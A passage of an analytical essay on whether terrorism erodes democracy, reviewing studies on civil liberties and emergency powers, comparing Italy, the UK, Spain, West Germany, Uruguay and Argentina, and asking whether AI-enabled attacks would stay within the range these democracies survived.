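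The study also can't show how often terrorism destroys democracy. Hunter left out every year in which a country scored below 6 on a standard democracy scale that runs from −10 to 10, so Argentina is excluded from the data once the army takes over. His results describe the loss of rights in countries that remain democracies, as the four European countries did.

When Hunter counted separatists such as the IRA as domestic, domestic terrorism predicted worse civil liberties ratings in all nine tests, while international terrorism was significantly linked to worse ratings in only one. If this pattern holds for AI-enabled attacks, those by foreign hackers might damage civil liberties less than those by citizens. But governments that cannot tell who is responsible may respond to both in the same way.

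Governments tend to react to attacks with emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that more attacks made a state of emergency more likely, and that repression then increased substantially. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to object. Countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks, which might mean that emergencies don't work, or that governments declare them where attacks are likely to continue.

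Written limits may restrain governments less than their drafters hope. In a later paper, *Much Ado about Nothing?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2025) found that governments' responses to terrorism depended on the attacks themselves and not on counterterrorism laws or constitutional constraints.

Severe repression seems to require a bigger threat than most terrorism poses. *The Use of Repression as Response to Domestic Dissent* examined 149 countries between 1977 and 2002 and found that guerrilla warfare was the only kind of dissent that made state terror more likely to begin. Democracy and a long period without repression both lowered that risk.

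Leaders in democracies do not seem to gain or lose office because of terrorism, according to Adam and Tsavou, who used data from 1970 to 2015. Rulers of electoral autocracies, which hold elections but do not let the opposition compete fairly, were more likely to lose power after attacks. Adam and Tsavou think the attacks split the ruler's allies. A strongman who wins power by promising order might therefore be in more danger from the next attack than an elected prime minister would be.

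### Which came first

Terrorism could lead to a loss of freedom, and a loss of freedom could also affect the amount of terrorism. Lott, Croissant and Trinn (2023), in *The Ambivalent Effect of Autocratization on Domestic Terrorism*, examined 182 countries between 1970 and 2020, including 32 episodes in which a democracy became less democratic. They compared the change in attacks in those countries with the change in countries that had no such episode. Three to five years after democracy began to decline, there were about 20 fewer attacks. When autocracies became harsher, attacks rose by about 10 to 14 over the first two years.

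Some of the 20 missing attacks may have gone unreported, since governments that weaken democracy often weaken the press too. If the fall is real, a leader consolidating power can truthfully say, at least for a few years, that terrorism has fallen. It would also complicate studies like Hunter's, because if losing democracy reduces terrorism, a simple comparison between countries would understate the harm terrorism does to democracy. Hunter measured attacks before changes in rights to avoid this problem, but that does not help if something else, such as a weak government, causes both the attacks and the loss of rights.

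Researchers disagree about whether democracies attract terrorism. Lott and colleagues describe some who think that freedom of movement, legal protections and press coverage make democracies easier and more rewarding to attack, and others who think elections and rights give people peaceful ways to get what they want. A third group expects the most attacks in countries between full democracy and full dictatorship. *Fighting Terrorism* supports the second view with nearly two decades of data, in which high-quality democracies had fewer attacks, fewer deaths and a slower increase in terrorism than other countries. The real advantage could be larger, because attacks are better reported in democracies.

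Past dictatorship may also matter. Lott and colleagues cite research by Joshua Tschantret, who found more terrorism in democracies that had previously broken down. Groups that a dictatorship excluded keep their grievances and gain the freedom to organise when democracy returns. That would fit Spain, where ETA killed most of its victims after Franco's death.

### Why some democracies survived

| Country | Democracy when violence peaked | Who led the fight | Did the main parties agree? | Result |
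|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Over 30 years old | Police and magistrates | Yes, by 1978 | Survived |
| United Kingdom | Long established | The army, then increasingly the police | In London, but not in Belfast | Survived, with direct rule in Northern Ireland |
| Spain | Under five years old | Police and Civil Guard | Mostly | Survived a coup attempt |
| West Germany | Under 30 years old | Police | Yes | Survived |
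| Uruguay | About 30 years since the last coup | The army, from 1971 | No | Fell in 1973 |
| Argentina | Restored in 1973 | The army, nationwide from 1975 | No | Fell in 1976 |

Wealth explains much of why these democracies survived. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Italy, the United Kingdom and West Germany were well above that level. But Spain was only about as rich as Argentina in the mid-1970s, so wealth does not explain why democracy survived in Spain but fell in Argentina.

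**The age of a democracy** explains less about whether it survives. Spain's survived even though its constitution was just over two years old when Tejero entered parliament, while Uruguay's fell despite having been one of the most stable in Latin America.

**Agreement among parties** fits all six cases at the national level. Italy's Communists supported the government against the Red Brigades, and after the Spanish coup attempt politicians from the Communists to the right marched together in Madrid. In Argentina, by contrast, the governing Peronist movement had produced both guerrillas and death squads. When Uruguay's army defied the president in February 1973, the Communist Party and the main unions at first welcomed it, hoping the officers were progressive. Officers considering a coup could see that their opponents would not unite against them. But agreement also made abuses easier, because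 few politicians objected when the British and West German parliaments passed harsh laws in a few days.

**Working courts** helped these democracies survive, despite many failures. British judges imprisoned innocent people and Spanish judges took years to convict officials, but civilian courts in both countries kept the power to decide such cases. Uruguay gave much of that power to the army almost a year before its coup.

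**Civilian control of the army** best distinguishes the democracies that survived from those that fell, but this is partly circular, because a coup is by definition a loss of control. Who fought the terrorists before any coup is more informative. Italy, Spain and West Germany relied mainly on police forces, some of them militarised, while Uruguay and Argentina gave the job to the army. The United Kingdom sent thousands of soldiers to Northern Ireland without suffering a coup, but its army had no tradition of interfering in politics, and from the mid-1970s London gave the police the leading role.

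Six countries are too few to separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. Rich countries usually have more obedient armies, and parties find it easier to agree when the army won't help any of them take power. Survival was also not inevitable, since in Spain it depended on decisions that a few commanders made overnight.

### Whether AI-enabled attacks would stay within this range

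The bank break-ins and outages of 2026 did more harm to data, money and travel than to lives. They were less deadly than even the West German campaign, although they affected far more people. Italy's experience suggests that a country can live with several attacks a day for years if most are small and daily life continues between them. A country could probably live with frequent AI-enabled fraud and short outages too.

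A very large attack would go beyond what these democracies survived. Northern Ireland's death rate from the conflict in 1972 would mean about 109,000 deaths a year in the United States today, which is hard to imagine from hacking but possible from an engineered pandemic. Even then, the number of deaths might not decide whether people turn to a strongman. Covid-19 killed roughly 350,000 Americans in 2020, slightly more per head than homicide killed in El Salvador in 2015, and voters removed the president that November. A pandemic that people believed an enemy had released could have a very different effect, and no democracy has been through one.

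AI-enabled attacks could also spread across a whole country. Most British and Spanish voters lived far from the worst violence, and London could govern Northern Ireland from outside. If a country's power grid and banks failed everywhere at once, its government would have no calm region to rely on and no larger state to step in.

The methods that ended the European campaigns may not work against thousands of unconnected people using the same open-weight model. Italian police turned captured members of the Red Brigades into informers, and the British government negotiated with the IRA's political allies. Both methods depend on an organisation whose members know one another and whose leaders can order them to stop. Unconnected attackers would have no leaders to negotiate with, and arresting one would reveal little about the rest.

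Governments would probably rely on intelligence agencies and AI developers instead of soldiers to fight hackers, which would prevent the most common way a terrorist campaign leads to a coup. But those agencies and companies could acquire files, access and influence over politicians much as Uruguay's army did, which helped close parliament 21 months after taking charge of the fight against terrorism.
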